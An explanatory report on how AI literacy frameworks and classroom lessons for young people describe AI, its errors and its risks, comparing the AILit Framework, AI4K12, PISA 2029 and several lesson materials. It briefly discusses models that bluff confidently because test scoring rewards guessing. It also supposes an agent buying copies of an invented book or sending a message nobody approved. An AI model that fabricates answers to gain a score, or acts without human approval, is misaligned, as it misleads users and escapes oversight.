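# How AI literacy curricula for young people frame risk and model limitations

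## AI literacy, and three ways of describing AI to young people

AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs to understand, judge and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many schools now teach it, either in computing lessons or as part of other subjects. Before teachers can explain where AI fails, they have to say what it is, and their teaching materials describe it in different ways. Some present AI as a tool that people use, some as a machine that reproduces patterns in data, and others as a system that pursues goals and takes actions. Each description is a framing, which means it makes some expectations about AI more natural than others, including expectations about when to believe what an AI system produces.

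Most researchers start from the definition that Long and Magerko proposed in *What is AI Literacy?* (2020) after reviewing 150 documents, from university syllabuses to opinion polls. They define AI literacy as a set of competencies with which people can evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and "use AI as a tool online, at home, and in the workplace". This definition describes AI both as something to work with and as something to use. The paper lists seventeen competencies, including recognising AI, knowing which problems it handles well and which badly, imagining what future AI might do, and understanding that some systems act physically on the world. Learners do not need to know how to program. The newer definition in the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, which sets out the international AILit Framework for schools, adds attitudes to knowledge and skills,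 so it covers whether pupils bother to check an answer as well as whether they know how.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 shifted the pupil's task from training a small model to judging the output of a very large one. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, reviewed 124 studies, nearly all published between 2020 and July 2024. In the older kind of school project, pupils learned how computers derive rules from data (machine learning) or discussed the ethics of such systems, and often did both. In one, 29 pupils in grades 7 to 10 trained image-processing networks to steer robot cars. School curricula that combined the technical and social sides, without generative AI, made up half of the studies from 2021 and 15% of those from 2024. Studies that treated AI purely as a tool rose from none before 2023 to three in 2023 and nineteen in 2024 up to July, though sixteen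 of those twenty-two concerned students past school age. These figures count research papers, and classroom teaching may have changed faster or slower. Age limits kept many younger pupils off the chatbots (ChatGPT's rules excluded children under 13), so several researchers showed classes examples of ChatGPT making obvious mistakes and asked what might have caused them.

### How a chatbot produces text, and what makes an agent

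A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a model that developers train on text to predict what comes next. Text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again, producing even a whole essay one token at a time. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. In post-training, developers adjust the model further with examples and scores so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

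Much of a language model's output is true because much of its training text is true. But no step in generating the output checks it against a record of what exists, unless developers add one, such as a web search. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title.

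Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model can learn spelling because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Post-training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also reject the popular idea that hallucinations come from models being "autocomplete". They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and they attribute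 the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever order it produces the words in.

An AI agent, as the term is now used, is an LLM inside a program that can carry out actions the model requests. The program gives the model a goal and a list of permitted operations, such as searching the web, running code, editing a file or sending a message. When the model's output requests one of these in the agreed format, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model produces the next step. This repeats until the output marks the task as finished, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. In 2020, Long and Magerko classed AI that acts under robotics, with wheels and sensors. This newer kind of agent needs only software, and the model inside may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window. But an agent can act on a mistake before anyone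 reads it. If the model invents a book title, for example, an agent with access to a school's ordering account could try to buy copies.

### One invented title, described three ways

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer reading list that included *Tidewater Dreams*, a nonexistent climate novel attributed to the real novelist Isabel Allende. A freelance writer used AI to help compile the list and did not check the results, as Bauder (2025) reported in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*. Only five of the fifteen titles were real, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*.

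Professionals make this mistake on a large scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the share of untraceable references in research papers before and after chatbots came into use. From the increase, they estimated that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. In preprints from one of these collections that later appeared in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

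Suppose, then, that a pupil asks a chatbot for a novel to write about and gets *Tidewater Dreams*.

Under the tool framing, the user is responsible for choosing a tool that does the job badly and for not checking the result. The freelance writer took this view and called what happened "a really stupid error on my part". The user's request also matters. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that had not asked for any, so every invented reference in the audit followed a request for references. The pupil's next step is to use a better tool for the job, the library catalogue. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross gave researchers much the same advice after chatbots sent people looking for archives that had never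 existed.

The pattern-matcher framing starts with how the model works. Its training text includes the authors, titles and blurbs of many novels, and it produces text in the same form whether or not the book was ever published. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) also traced these requests to models designed to predict patterns. A pupil who understands this will not treat a polished blurb as evidence that a book is real, and will be most careful with details that no pattern could supply, such as titles, dates and page numbers. The pupil still checks the catalogue, but for a reason that also applies to birthdays and court cases.

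Described as an agent, the system had the goal of supplying a book that fitted the request, and it reached that goal in the way training had rewarded, by filling the gap with a confident answer. Describing it this way doesn't require claiming that it has a mind. Kalai and colleagues use this kind of description when they compare models to students who bluff in exams, but they describe the model as a pattern-matcher when they explain pretraining, and their paper needs both descriptions. The agent description gives the pupil other things to find out: what the system was set to achieve, whether it searched any catalogue, and what it is allowed to do next. If it can place orders or send the list to the class, a person should approve that step first.

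These descriptions can all be true of the same event, and people combine them. The AILit Framework, for instance, joins two of them in the phrase "a nonhuman tool that produces outputs based on patterns of data". The descriptions differ in what they lead a pupil to look at.

School materials mostly argue against a different description, the companion framing, which presents AI as a social partner with intentions or feelings. People who see AI this way may explain a wrong answer by saying that the chatbot lied or wanted to please. They then naturally ask whether it is sure, and are reassured when it apologises. Kalai and colleagues showed how unreliable such reassurance is when they told a model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asking again can still be useful, because answers that change between attempts are a warning sign.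 Asking other models can also help. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% where three or more models agreed on a citation. Both checks work by sampling and comparing outputs, and neither depends on whether a chatbot is sincere.

Anthropomorphism is attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, and small choices of wording encourage it. Long and Magerko cite research in which people found a system's recommendation more intelligent when the explanation was "it seemed like something you would enjoy" than when it was a percentage of similarity to earlier choices.

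The agent and companion framings are easy to confuse because both attribute goals to AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) based three videos about LLMs on the three stances that the philosopher Daniel Dennett said one can take towards a complex system. A machine video explained the mechanism (the physical stance), a tool video explained what LLMs are for (the design stance), and a companion video described them as possible social partners with agency and intentions (the intentional stance). Dennett's stock example of the intentional stance, however, was a chess computer, whose moves one can predict by supposing that it wants to win, without supposing that it likes anybody. Chen and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for such a system. Neither does Gu and Ericson's, which sorts lessons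 by whether they treat AI as technical detail, as a tool or as a social force. Finding harm in the companion framing is therefore not a test of the agent framing.

### When to accept an answer

Each framing is partly meant to get pupils to accept AI output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Four outcomes are possible, because the output can be right or wrong and pupils can accept or reject it.

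| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats them as opposite failures and distinguishes both from trust. Trust is a state of mind, while reliance is a behaviour. The two don't always match, since a pupil in a hurry may copy an answer she doubts.

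Someone who believed the whole newspaper list would have accepted ten invented books, while someone who dismissed it all would have rejected five real ones. The dismissive reader makes fewer mistakes, but neither can tell a real title from an invented one. Discrimination is the ability to tell them apart, as distinct from a general readiness to accept or reject. It usually takes work, and checking only part of a list can mislead. The first real book came eleventh, according to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025), so anyone who looked up only the last five titles would have found nothing wrong. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. A pupil with calibrated trust might accept a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis with little checking but look up every book it recommends.

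A fall in trust is therefore not by itself an improvement. In an invented example, a chatbot gives a pupil 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Before any lesson, the pupil accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers, which makes 74 correct decisions (72 right answers accepted and 2 wrong ones rejected). After a lesson about alarming chatbot errors, the pupil accepts only half of each. Overreliance drops from 18 cases to 10, and a teacher who counted only those would report success. But the pupil now rejects 40 right answers instead of 8, and correct decisions fall to 50.

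If a different lesson had taught the pupil to look up names, dates and titles, the pupil might still accept 90% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. The pupil would then make 88 correct decisions and accept 76 answers overall, down from 90. A questionnaire that measured only how much pupils trust AI would probably show a drop after both lessons, with the bigger drop after the worse lesson.

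The damage each error does also matters. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times the damage of rejecting a right one, the alarming lesson leads to less damage than no lesson (140 units against 188), and for questions about medicines one might reasonably prefer a pupil who is too suspicious. The lesson in looking things up still leads to far less damage than either, at 48 units.

### Three meanings of "risk"

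The table covers only wrong output, such as an invented title, a bad sum or a false date, which is one of the things that teachers and curriculum authors mean by "risk". Pupils can often deal with such errors on their own by checking.

A broader sense is harm to the user or to other people, which may or may not involve an error. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six non-existent cases, a harm caused by wrong output. They also describe people who lose the habit of thinking a problem through, or who become attached to a chatbot in place of friends, which could happen even if every answer were fine. Some of the people harmed never used the system. According to Vergano, the Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and its staff spend time trying to prove that unique records do not exist.

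"Risk" can also mean harm from systems that act autonomously or that people misuse. Long and Magerko's 2020 list of ethical issues for learners already included such harms. Alongside privacy, jobs and bias, it lists the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, and worries about AI deliberately hurting people. It also gives the example of a self-driving car that goes 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to reach the airport as fast as possible. The car follows the instruction literally, but the instruction left out most of what the passenger wanted. The list does not specifically include a model's own false statements; "misinformation" there refers to social media and search algorithms that promote clickbait.

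Misuse differs again, because the system may do exactly what its user intended. A pupil who has learned to look up book titles is better protected against wrong output, but that habit helps little when an agent has sent a message that nobody approved, or when a classmate has used an image generator to make a convincing and humiliating fake photograph.

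## What international frameworks and national curricula say AI is

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD published the final AILit Framework, which sets out what primary and secondary pupils should learn about AI. Schools don't have to follow it, and the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* presents it as a common reference that countries can adapt. Its wording is still likely to spread. More than 2,000 people commented on the draft, and many had already begun adapting it for their own schools, according to the German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD and European Union, 2026).

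The framework contains nineteen competences in four domains: seven in Engage with AI, and four each in Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, each with a classroom activity. The levels don't correspond to ages, because pupils start with very different experience of AI.

### A non-human tool and a creative partner

The Engage with AI domain is the foundation for the others, and its second competence covers how to describe AI. At the basic level, pupils learn to see AI as "a non-human tool" that works from patterns in data and has no real grasp of context or meaning. In the activity, the teacher introduces common phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands". Pupils pick out the misleading ones, explain why they are misleading and write better descriptions. The OECD gives no sample answers, but a class might replace "the AI thinks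 this is a cat" with "the program gave 'cat' the highest score".

At the intermediate level, pupils make a poster, video or podcast about a myth that other pupils believe, such as "AI is always correct". At the advanced level, they compare the design choices that make some AI tools seem friendly or human, and practise explaining the same tools without attributing human qualities to them. In a related activity elsewhere in the domain, pupils search screenshots of chatbots for features that might keep people using the product, including "streak" counts, character names and overly agreeable replies.

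All this explicitly contradicts the framing of AI as a companion, as do the framework's knowledge statements, which list what pupils should know. The first begins "AI is not human". According to others, generative AI works with probabilities, and AI simulates emotions, ethical reasoning and originality in its output but has none of them.

The agent framing appears mostly in passages that pupils would not normally see. The framework's definition of AI, borrowed from the EU's AI Act, is a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that works out, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. A box warning against mistaking AI for a person explains that AI systems produce results statistically likely to achieve an objective or earn a reward, without awareness, understanding or intention. This is close to describing an agent without a mind.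 However, the sentence pupils learn at the basic level mentions patterns but not objectives.

The glossary's wording is even looser. In it, the OECD and European Union define AI agents as advanced systems designed to reason autonomously and to plan and carry out complex tasks based on higher-level goals. The entry on neural networks, taken from an older set of classroom guides, states that machines with such networks learn from experience just as people do, a claim that a pupil who had done the "AI thinks" exercise could fairly reject.

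The same pupil might also object to the motto of the second domain, "Use AI as a creative partner while maintaining human agency", because it is hard to reconcile with a quotation on the AILit Framework's website that describes AI as "an amazingly efficient mechanical tool". The page introducing the domain goes further in treating AI as a partner, quoting Victor Lee of Stanford University, one of the experts behind the framework, on the value of having "a thought partner that I can improvise with".

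One can defend "partner" as a figure of speech for a way of working in which a pupil proposes something, looks at the result and revises. The text below the motto supports this reading, since it treats AI as a vehicle for the pupil's own ideas. But a partner normally shares one's aims, and the language competence exists because pupils may take such words literally. The framework would be more consistent if lessons that correct "AI thinks" also discussed "AI is my creative partner".

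The third domain, Manage AI, is about dividing work between people and AI. This causes less trouble because people routinely delegate to machines without supposing that the machines have minds. Delegation also raises questions that apply to AI agents: which steps to hand over, when to check progress, and when a person should step in. At the advanced level, pupils set checkpoints for a project and change the division of labour if the AI's output misses its target.

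In nearly all of the activities, the work delegated to AI is producing text, images or suggestions for someone to look at. The clearest exception is a lesson on self-driving cars, in which pupils watch videos and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. No activity has pupils decide what an AI agent may do with an email account or a payment card.

### Errors, harms and autonomous systems

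The framework covers wrong output well. Pupils check an AI solution to a maths problem against their teacher's method, and check AI-generated restaurant tips for their home town against other sources. The knowledge statements add two limitations: the same input can produce different outputs, and with some systems it is difficult or impossible to find out how the algorithm reached its result.

The range of harms is also wide, including bias, loss of privacy, copying artists' work, manipulation, emotional attachment to chatbots, and a decline in pupils' own thinking when they rely on AI too much. Pupils are also expected to avoid using AI for cyberbullying or deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). AI's use of energy and natural resources has its own competence at all three levels.

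The framework has no such competence for autonomous action. Its knowledge statements mention "varying" autonomy, and one explains reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward. That is useful background for understanding how a system could pursue the wrong goal, but the framework doesn't make that connection. The glossary also defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and says that no such system currently exists.

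### What changed after the draft

The OECD's draft of May 2025 had twenty-two competences. One of them, listed last in the domain on creating with AI, required pupils to explain AI in "precise language that avoids anthropomorphism". In the final version it moved to second place in the foundational domain, and its title now refers to clearing up "common misconceptions". The new title is broader because it also covers misconceptions that don't treat AI as human, such as "AI is always correct".

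Several other changes reduced the language of teamwork. The draft had one competence on collaborating with generative AI and another on directing it. The final text merges much of their content under the verb "direct". It also drops a separate competence on delegating tasks and adds one on monitoring AI throughout a project. The draft's description of collaboration with people and AI included "collaborating tactfully" and practising "relationship-building skills", but left unclear whether these applied to AI as well as people. The final version describes a pupil who states goals and limits, evaluates the results, and relies on classmates and teachers for ethical judgement.

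The changes didn't all go in one direction, though. "Creative partner" is new in the final text.

People consulted on the OECD and European Union's draft framework thought it was too positive about AI in pupils' lives and asked for more healthy scepticism. They also wanted more on self-reflection, including how pupils deal with companion apps, recognise manipulation and set boundaries. The OECD and European Union responded by stating explicitly that AI is not human and warning about AI companions, citing a survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used one. They also added "reflective" to the list of attitudes that pupils should develop.

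In its account of the revision, the OECD stresses that refusing to use AI, or limiting its use, can be "a responsible and informed choice". The draft already had a competence on deciding whether to use AI and a sentence on when to avoid it altogether, and the final version expands on this idea. The problem-solving skill, which covered "when and how" to use AI in the draft, now also covers whether to use it. In one new activity, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure", then defend their choice.

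By contrast, the revision reduced the coverage of agents. The draft's explanation of what AI is listed "autonomous agents" beside recommenders and generative AI, and mentioned systems "executing sequences of actions". Neither phrase appears in the final knowledge statements or competences, so only the glossary explains what an agent is. Between 2025 and 2026 the framework added a good deal about chatbots that pupils might befriend, an understandable priority given what teachers were seeing. But it lost a little about software that acts on pupils' behalf, which leaves a gap.

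### An older framework built around agents

The best-known American framework had started from the idea of agents. In 2019, AI4K12, an initiative of two US associations, one for AI researchers and one for computer science teachers, published five "big ideas": computers perceive the world using sensors; agents maintain representations of the world and use them for reasoning; computers can learn from data; intelligent agents need many kinds of knowledge to interact naturally with people; and AI can affect society for better and for worse.

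"Agent" here has its textbook meaning of anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs and thermostats both qualify, since the definition doesn't require a language model or access to a user's email. A route planner illustrates the second idea. It stores a map (the representation), searches it for the shortest path (the reasoning) and recommends a turn. AI4K12 also cautioned on its poster that agents do not think the way a human does, so pupils met the word "reasoning" together with that warning.

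The AILit Framework draws on this work for its technical content, including the nature of AI and the role of training data. It also cites Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard university textbook, which is organised around the intelligent agent. The framework kept the material on data and patterns from these sources but left out most of the material on agents. A plausible reason is that by 2025 pupils mainly encountered AI as a chatbot, and "agent" had come to suggest a person or a product. The omission removed a way AI4K12 had given teachers to talk about goals and actions without making any claim about feelings.

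### Will the foundation last?

The OECD claims that the Engage with AI competences give pupils a grounding that "endures as technologies emerge and their usage changes". The earlier draft was more cautious. It allowed that competences might change over time and called the underlying knowledge, skills and attitudes the durable part.

The evidence for either version is that the people consulted thought its competences reflected realistic uses of AI and would stay valid as the technology developed. Experienced teachers may well be right that the competences will last, but this is a forecast, and nobody has yet taught the framework to pupils and tested them on a later kind of system.

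Advice to compare an answer with a trusted source should remain useful whatever produced the answer, but statements about what AI cannot do go out of date faster. AI4K12's poster told pupils that AI systems could use language only to a limited extent and lacked the conversational ability of even a child. That was reasonable in 2019, but within four years pupils were chatting to systems that clearly contradicted it. The AILit Framework makes similar claims, including that AI lacks originality and that artificial general intelligence does not exist. Whatever the merits of these claims in 2026, teachers should treat them as descriptions of AI when the framework was written.

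### UNESCO, the Council of Europe and national curricula

UNESCO's *AI Competency Framework for Students* (Miao, Shiohira and Lao, 2024) sets out twelve competences in four areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. Pupils progress from understanding to applying to creating. The first competence, on human agency, includes recognising that people direct AI and that its creators' decisions affect other people's rights. This resembles the tool framing, in which a pupil who picks the wrong tool is typically at fault, but UNESCO's approach would also have the class look at who built the tool and what they owe its users.

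The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, published *Artificial Intelligence and Education*, by Holmes, Persson and colleagues, in 2022. The report distinguishes a technological side of AI literacy, which covers how AI works, from a human side, which covers how AI affects people's privacy, choices and rights. It argues that schools should not teach the technological side without the human side.

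National curricula differ more than the international texts do. In 2020, South Korea's education ministry approved a high-school elective called *AI Basics*, which is unusually direct about agents. Its opening unit covers the concept and role of the intelligent agent. Pupils then study perception, search and reasoning, and machine learning, and a final unit covers biased data, ethical dilemmas and fairness. Pupils learn "agent" in its textbook sense, as an ordinary technical term, much as AI4K12 intended.

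China's 2022 curriculum standard for information technology, which covers the nine years of compulsory schooling, makes AI one of the subject's six strands. Its module for the oldest pupils explains AI as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power. This describes AI by its mechanism, but more broadly than pattern-matching, because it can include systems that search or follow rules. In 2025 the Chinese education ministry added guidance on generative AI that addresses risk partly by setting different rules for different ages. Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, while upper-secondary pupils may use it for inquiry.

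England's 2013 computing curriculum has pupils learn about algorithms, programming and data from the age of five but never mentions AI. A teacher in England who wanted a definition had to find one elsewhere, which helps explain why lesson materials from other sources matter so much.

### The PISA 2029 test

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will include an assessment of media and AI literacy in 2029. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the assessment will measure, divided into five competences: acting ethically and responsibly, accessing and using media, analysing and evaluating, participating and collaborating, and creating. The test "will place students in realistic digital situations", according to a comment in Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029*.

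In the draft's example task, a student receives instructions through a simulated chat tool and opens a website with a news item to analyse. In the simulated browser, the student can search by keyword in a new tab, go through the results and keep several pages open before submitting an answer. The task tests whether students check information, and what they believe AI is may have little effect on how well they do. A student who thinks of chatbots as friends could do as well as one who can explain next-word prediction, provided both look beyond the first page they open.

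The draft's framing of AI comes from media studies. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues describe AI-generated messages as the product of "human-machine collaboration", in which data, design and the user's input all shape the purpose and audience. Students should consider who made a message or system, for whom, and with what commercial or political interest. The draft also treats AI as a medium in its own right, for example when "friendship chatbots" become part of a young person's social life. Of the usual framings, this is closest to AI as a tool, with explicit attention to the companies that supply it.

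Vargas-Madriz and colleagues say in one sentence that the construction of messages, "whether by humans or AI systems", is a deliberate process shaped by strategic intent, whereas the AILit Framework denies that AI has intentions. The two claims are compatible if the intent belongs to the people who design and prompt the system, but the sentence doesn't make that clear. The draft is open to revision, and the wording would be easy to clarify.

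The assessment also covers less than the framework. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues leave the more technical understanding of different AI systems, and the uses of those systems outside media, mainly to the AILit Framework. If education ministries prepare pupils for what PISA measures, pupils will probably spend more lesson time learning to judge news and images than learning to supervise software that takes actions.

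The table compares five of these documents. "Autonomous systems" covers both the textbook agent and newer software that carries out tasks.

| Document | Year | Framing of AI | Limitations named | Risks named | Autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4K12's five big ideas | 2019 | Agents that perceive, represent and reason; computers that learn from data | Does not think as humans do; limited language | Harm to society alongside benefits | "Agent" is a basic concept |
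| South Korea's *AI Basics* | 2020 | Intelligent agent; machine learning | Biased data | Unfairness, ethical dilemmas | Part of the opening unit |
| OECD draft of the AILit Framework | 2025 | Tool, pattern-matcher and collaborator | No understanding or intent; bias; false content | Misinformation, bias, privacy, environmental cost | Listed among types of AI; a competence on delegation |
| OECD final AILit Framework | 2026 | Non-human tool, pattern-matcher, "creative partner" | As in the draft, plus varying outputs and opaque algorithms | As in the draft, with more on attachment, manipulation and wellbeing | Self-driving cars in one activity; agents in the glossary |
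| Vargas-Madriz and colleagues' PISA draft | 2026 | Medium and producer of messages, shaped by people | Errors and inappropriate responses | Misinformation, persuasion, surveillance, online abuse | Chatbots and recommenders that influence what people see |

### From the documents to the classroom

Comparing documents cannot show what teachers teach, which probably differs from what the documents contain. The OECD and European Union do not expect teachers to cover every part of the AILit Framework in equal depth, and encourage them to choose what suits their pupils. Two schools could both follow it faithfully while one spent its time on AI as a creative partner and the other on the phrase "AI thinks".

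Many teachers are also new to the subject. The framework cites the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, in which about one in three used AI and three in four reported lacking the knowledge and skills to teach with it. Close to 40% had received some training on AI. A teacher with little training may reasonably rely on a ready-made lesson, and then the lesson's wording matters more than the framework's.

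Frameworks and curricula are only indirect evidence of what pupils believe. Even the consultation is mostly evidence about adults, because young people made up 3% of those who answered the survey about the draft. A pupil can correct "AI thinks" on a worksheet and still confide in a chatbot, and only research with pupils can establish how often that happens.

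## Which risks and failures the lesson materials teach

Ready-made lessons on AI deal mostly with hallucination and bias. Pupils learn that a chatbot's answer can sound certain and still be false, that unrepresentative data leads to unfair results, and that they should check AI output. Fewer publishers offer lessons on chatbots that behave like friends, and AI agents hardly come up.

According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), early research on AI literacy in schools focused on basic computational thinking and what AI can do. Researchers have only recently begun to treat AI's limits and risks as a crucial part of the subject.

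### The misspelled map

In the summer of 2026, Amanda Bickerstaff led a training session on AI for teachers and principals from Charleston, South Carolina. She founded and runs AI for Education, an organisation that trains teachers and helps schools write AI policies. During the session, she asked an AI tool to "create a map of the world" and projected the result. The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and had misspellings or gibberish for dozens of other countries. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children "not to over trust these tools".

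Gecker and Bynum (2026) reported on the training for the Associated Press in *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI*. The headline suggests that children should stop trusting AI, but Bickerstaff warned only against trusting it too much. Ray Knauer, a Charleston teacher who attended, hoped to avoid both frightening students off AI and encouraging them "to run to it".

South Carolina has not published AI guidance for schools, so the Charleston district, which has 50,000 students, sought help from AI for Education and wrote its own policy. Student focus groups showed the district that AI use was widespread and that students had taught themselves. Middle and high school students now take a course built on familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper. They see that it may cite made-up studies in an authoritative tone, and the course text tells them to "always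 verify any factual information you get from GenAI". They also learn not to share personal information, because conversations can be stored, used for training or leaked.

Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it". Advice to check facts doesn't teach this, because it is meant for people who have already decided to use a chatbot. Checking also wouldn't help a pupil who has a chatbot write a personal reflection, because the pupil misses the point of the exercise even if there is nothing wrong with any sentence.

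The map is a quick, funny demonstration that needs no technical knowledge. But everyone in the auditorium already knew how to spell Egypt, whereas pupils mostly ask chatbots about things they don't yet know. Lehigh University's *AI Literacy in Education* has a better example for that situation, an AI-generated map of the Underground Railroad, the network of routes enslaved people in the United States used to escape to freedom. The country is recognisable and the place names are wildly wrong, but a pupil new to the subject may not be able to tell which ones.

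The Charleston map also shows a failure at drawing words inside a picture, which is a different task from answering in text. A tool that writes "Sopth" on a map may well list the countries of North Africa correctly. After the lesson, a pupil could trust that list too little. The pupil could also come to expect AI errors to look ridiculous, and so believe an invented book title because it looks normal.

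The result also depends on the tool. When Gizmodo (2026) asked four chatbots in August for a map of the United States, three drew it accurately and Google's Gemini invented places such as "Nontana". A teacher who doesn't test the prompt beforehand may show students an accurate map in a lesson meant to demonstrate errors.

### Practising on a chatbot that gets things wrong

In other lessons, pupils find the errors themselves. One comes from CodeAI, a major US provider of computing lessons, which announced in June 2026 that it was changing its name from Code.org (Langreo, 2026, *Momentum Builds to Expand Coding Education to Learning About AI*). In the 2024 version of its 45-minute lesson *Interacting with Language Models*, pupils start with a chatbot that answers most messages with "I'm not interested in that" because it has hidden instructions to do nothing except recommend food. Pupils then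 read its model card, a short guide to what the chatbot is for, after which they can talk to it without trouble.

Next, pupils adjust the software's temperature, a setting that controls how readily it picks less probable words. Higher temperatures make its answers more varied and less predictable. Finally, pupils try prompts that CodeAI chose because each should produce at least one inaccuracy. They look for the errors and check whether a different temperature changes them. Teachers tell the class that hallucinations "happen in every chatbot" and can keep a running chart of the ones pupils find, like the mistake charts in some maths lessons.

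This is better practice than laughing at a map, because the errors sit inside readable prose and pupils have to search for them. The part about temperature is less convincing. Teachers tell pupils that adjusting it "can help with hallucinations", while a note beside the activity warns that the differences will be small. The lesson ends with a discussion of AI in journalism, and one of CodeAI's examples of a reasonable pupil answer is that it might be acceptable with the temperature set very low. (Another is that news has to be factual, so AI shouldn't write it.)

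The first answer is wrong because lowering the temperature favours whatever the model already gives the highest probability, even if it is false. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to the wrong year for an event and 40% to the right one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 69% for the wrong year and 31% for the right one. The error becomes more common and more consistent, so asking again is less likely to expose it.

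Several programmes still have pupils look for errors but change what they do with them. In a 90-minute lesson from AI for Education's *Introduction to AI for Students*, each pupil acts as a "Hallucination Detective" who studies a real case, fact-checks a chatbot and presents ways to reduce the risk. Lane, who runs Machine Learning for Kids, has pupils build AI projects in Scratch, a programming language for children, so that they see "confidently wrong" answers in something they made and then try to make it more reliable. PBS's *AI Unlocked* (2025) puts more weight on the prompt. Pupils learn to specify a role, audience, purpose and other details before they judge the answer's accuracy, bias and credibility. That order could suggest that wrong answers come from poor prompts, which is only sometimes true.

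Experience AI, a programme by the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing charity, and the AI company Google DeepMind, covers Winthrop's question about when not to use AI. Its lesson for ages 11 to 14, *Large language models (LLMs) (11-14)*, compares chatbots with search engines and includes a part called "Not a human". It closes with "To LLM or not to LLM?", in which pupils decide whether a language model suits various realistic tasks. This makes deciding not to use AI an ordinary outcome of thinking about a task. PBS (2025) has a lesson with a similar aim, in which pupils consider when AI is an appropriate tool for their work.

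### How the lessons explain the errors

Lesson materials usually explain these errors by describing language models as pattern-matchers. Oak National Academy, a public body, publishes free lessons for teachers in England. Its lesson for 14- and 15-year-olds, *Chatbot applications and other LLMs*, lists as a misconception the idea that language models understand what they say, and gives the correction that they predict the most likely next word. Pocketmags reported in 2023 that the Raspberry Pi Foundation had made avoiding human-like descriptions of AI a core part of its teaching approach.

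Some lessons and educators still describe AI in human terms. The first unit of CodeAI's high-school course, in the Indiana edition *Computing Foundations for a Digital Age*, explains AI through patterns, training data and probability, but its lesson titles include "The AI's Brain" and "AI's Wild Imagination". Kristina Yamada, a technology specialist at Utah's board of education, suggested to Gecker and Bynum that younger children be told "A program can lie. A robot can lie". Yvette Renteria of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families and schools on media, told K-12 Dive that students must know chatbots are not people, but she also said that an AI system "starts to understand who you are". These phrases are catchy, and Yamada's at least conveys the warning in a few words, but they also give AI the human qualities that other lessons try to remove.

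Bias lessons rely even more heavily on the pattern-matcher explanation. In Common Sense Education's *How Does AI Learn?*, pupils train an image-recognition model and see how the amount and variety of their data affects what it can do. Common Sense Media's *Understanding AI Bias* applies the same reasoning to unfair output, explaining that biased or incomplete data can make the AI biased too. At the Indian Community School, an intertribal school in Wisconsin, children as young as seven or eight explore this without a computer by sorting buttons by size, colour or shape and arguing over the ones that fit no category. Morales, who leads technology at the school, explains in *Finding Our Way Forward* that the ambiguous buttons stand for data that could "confuse" a machine during training.

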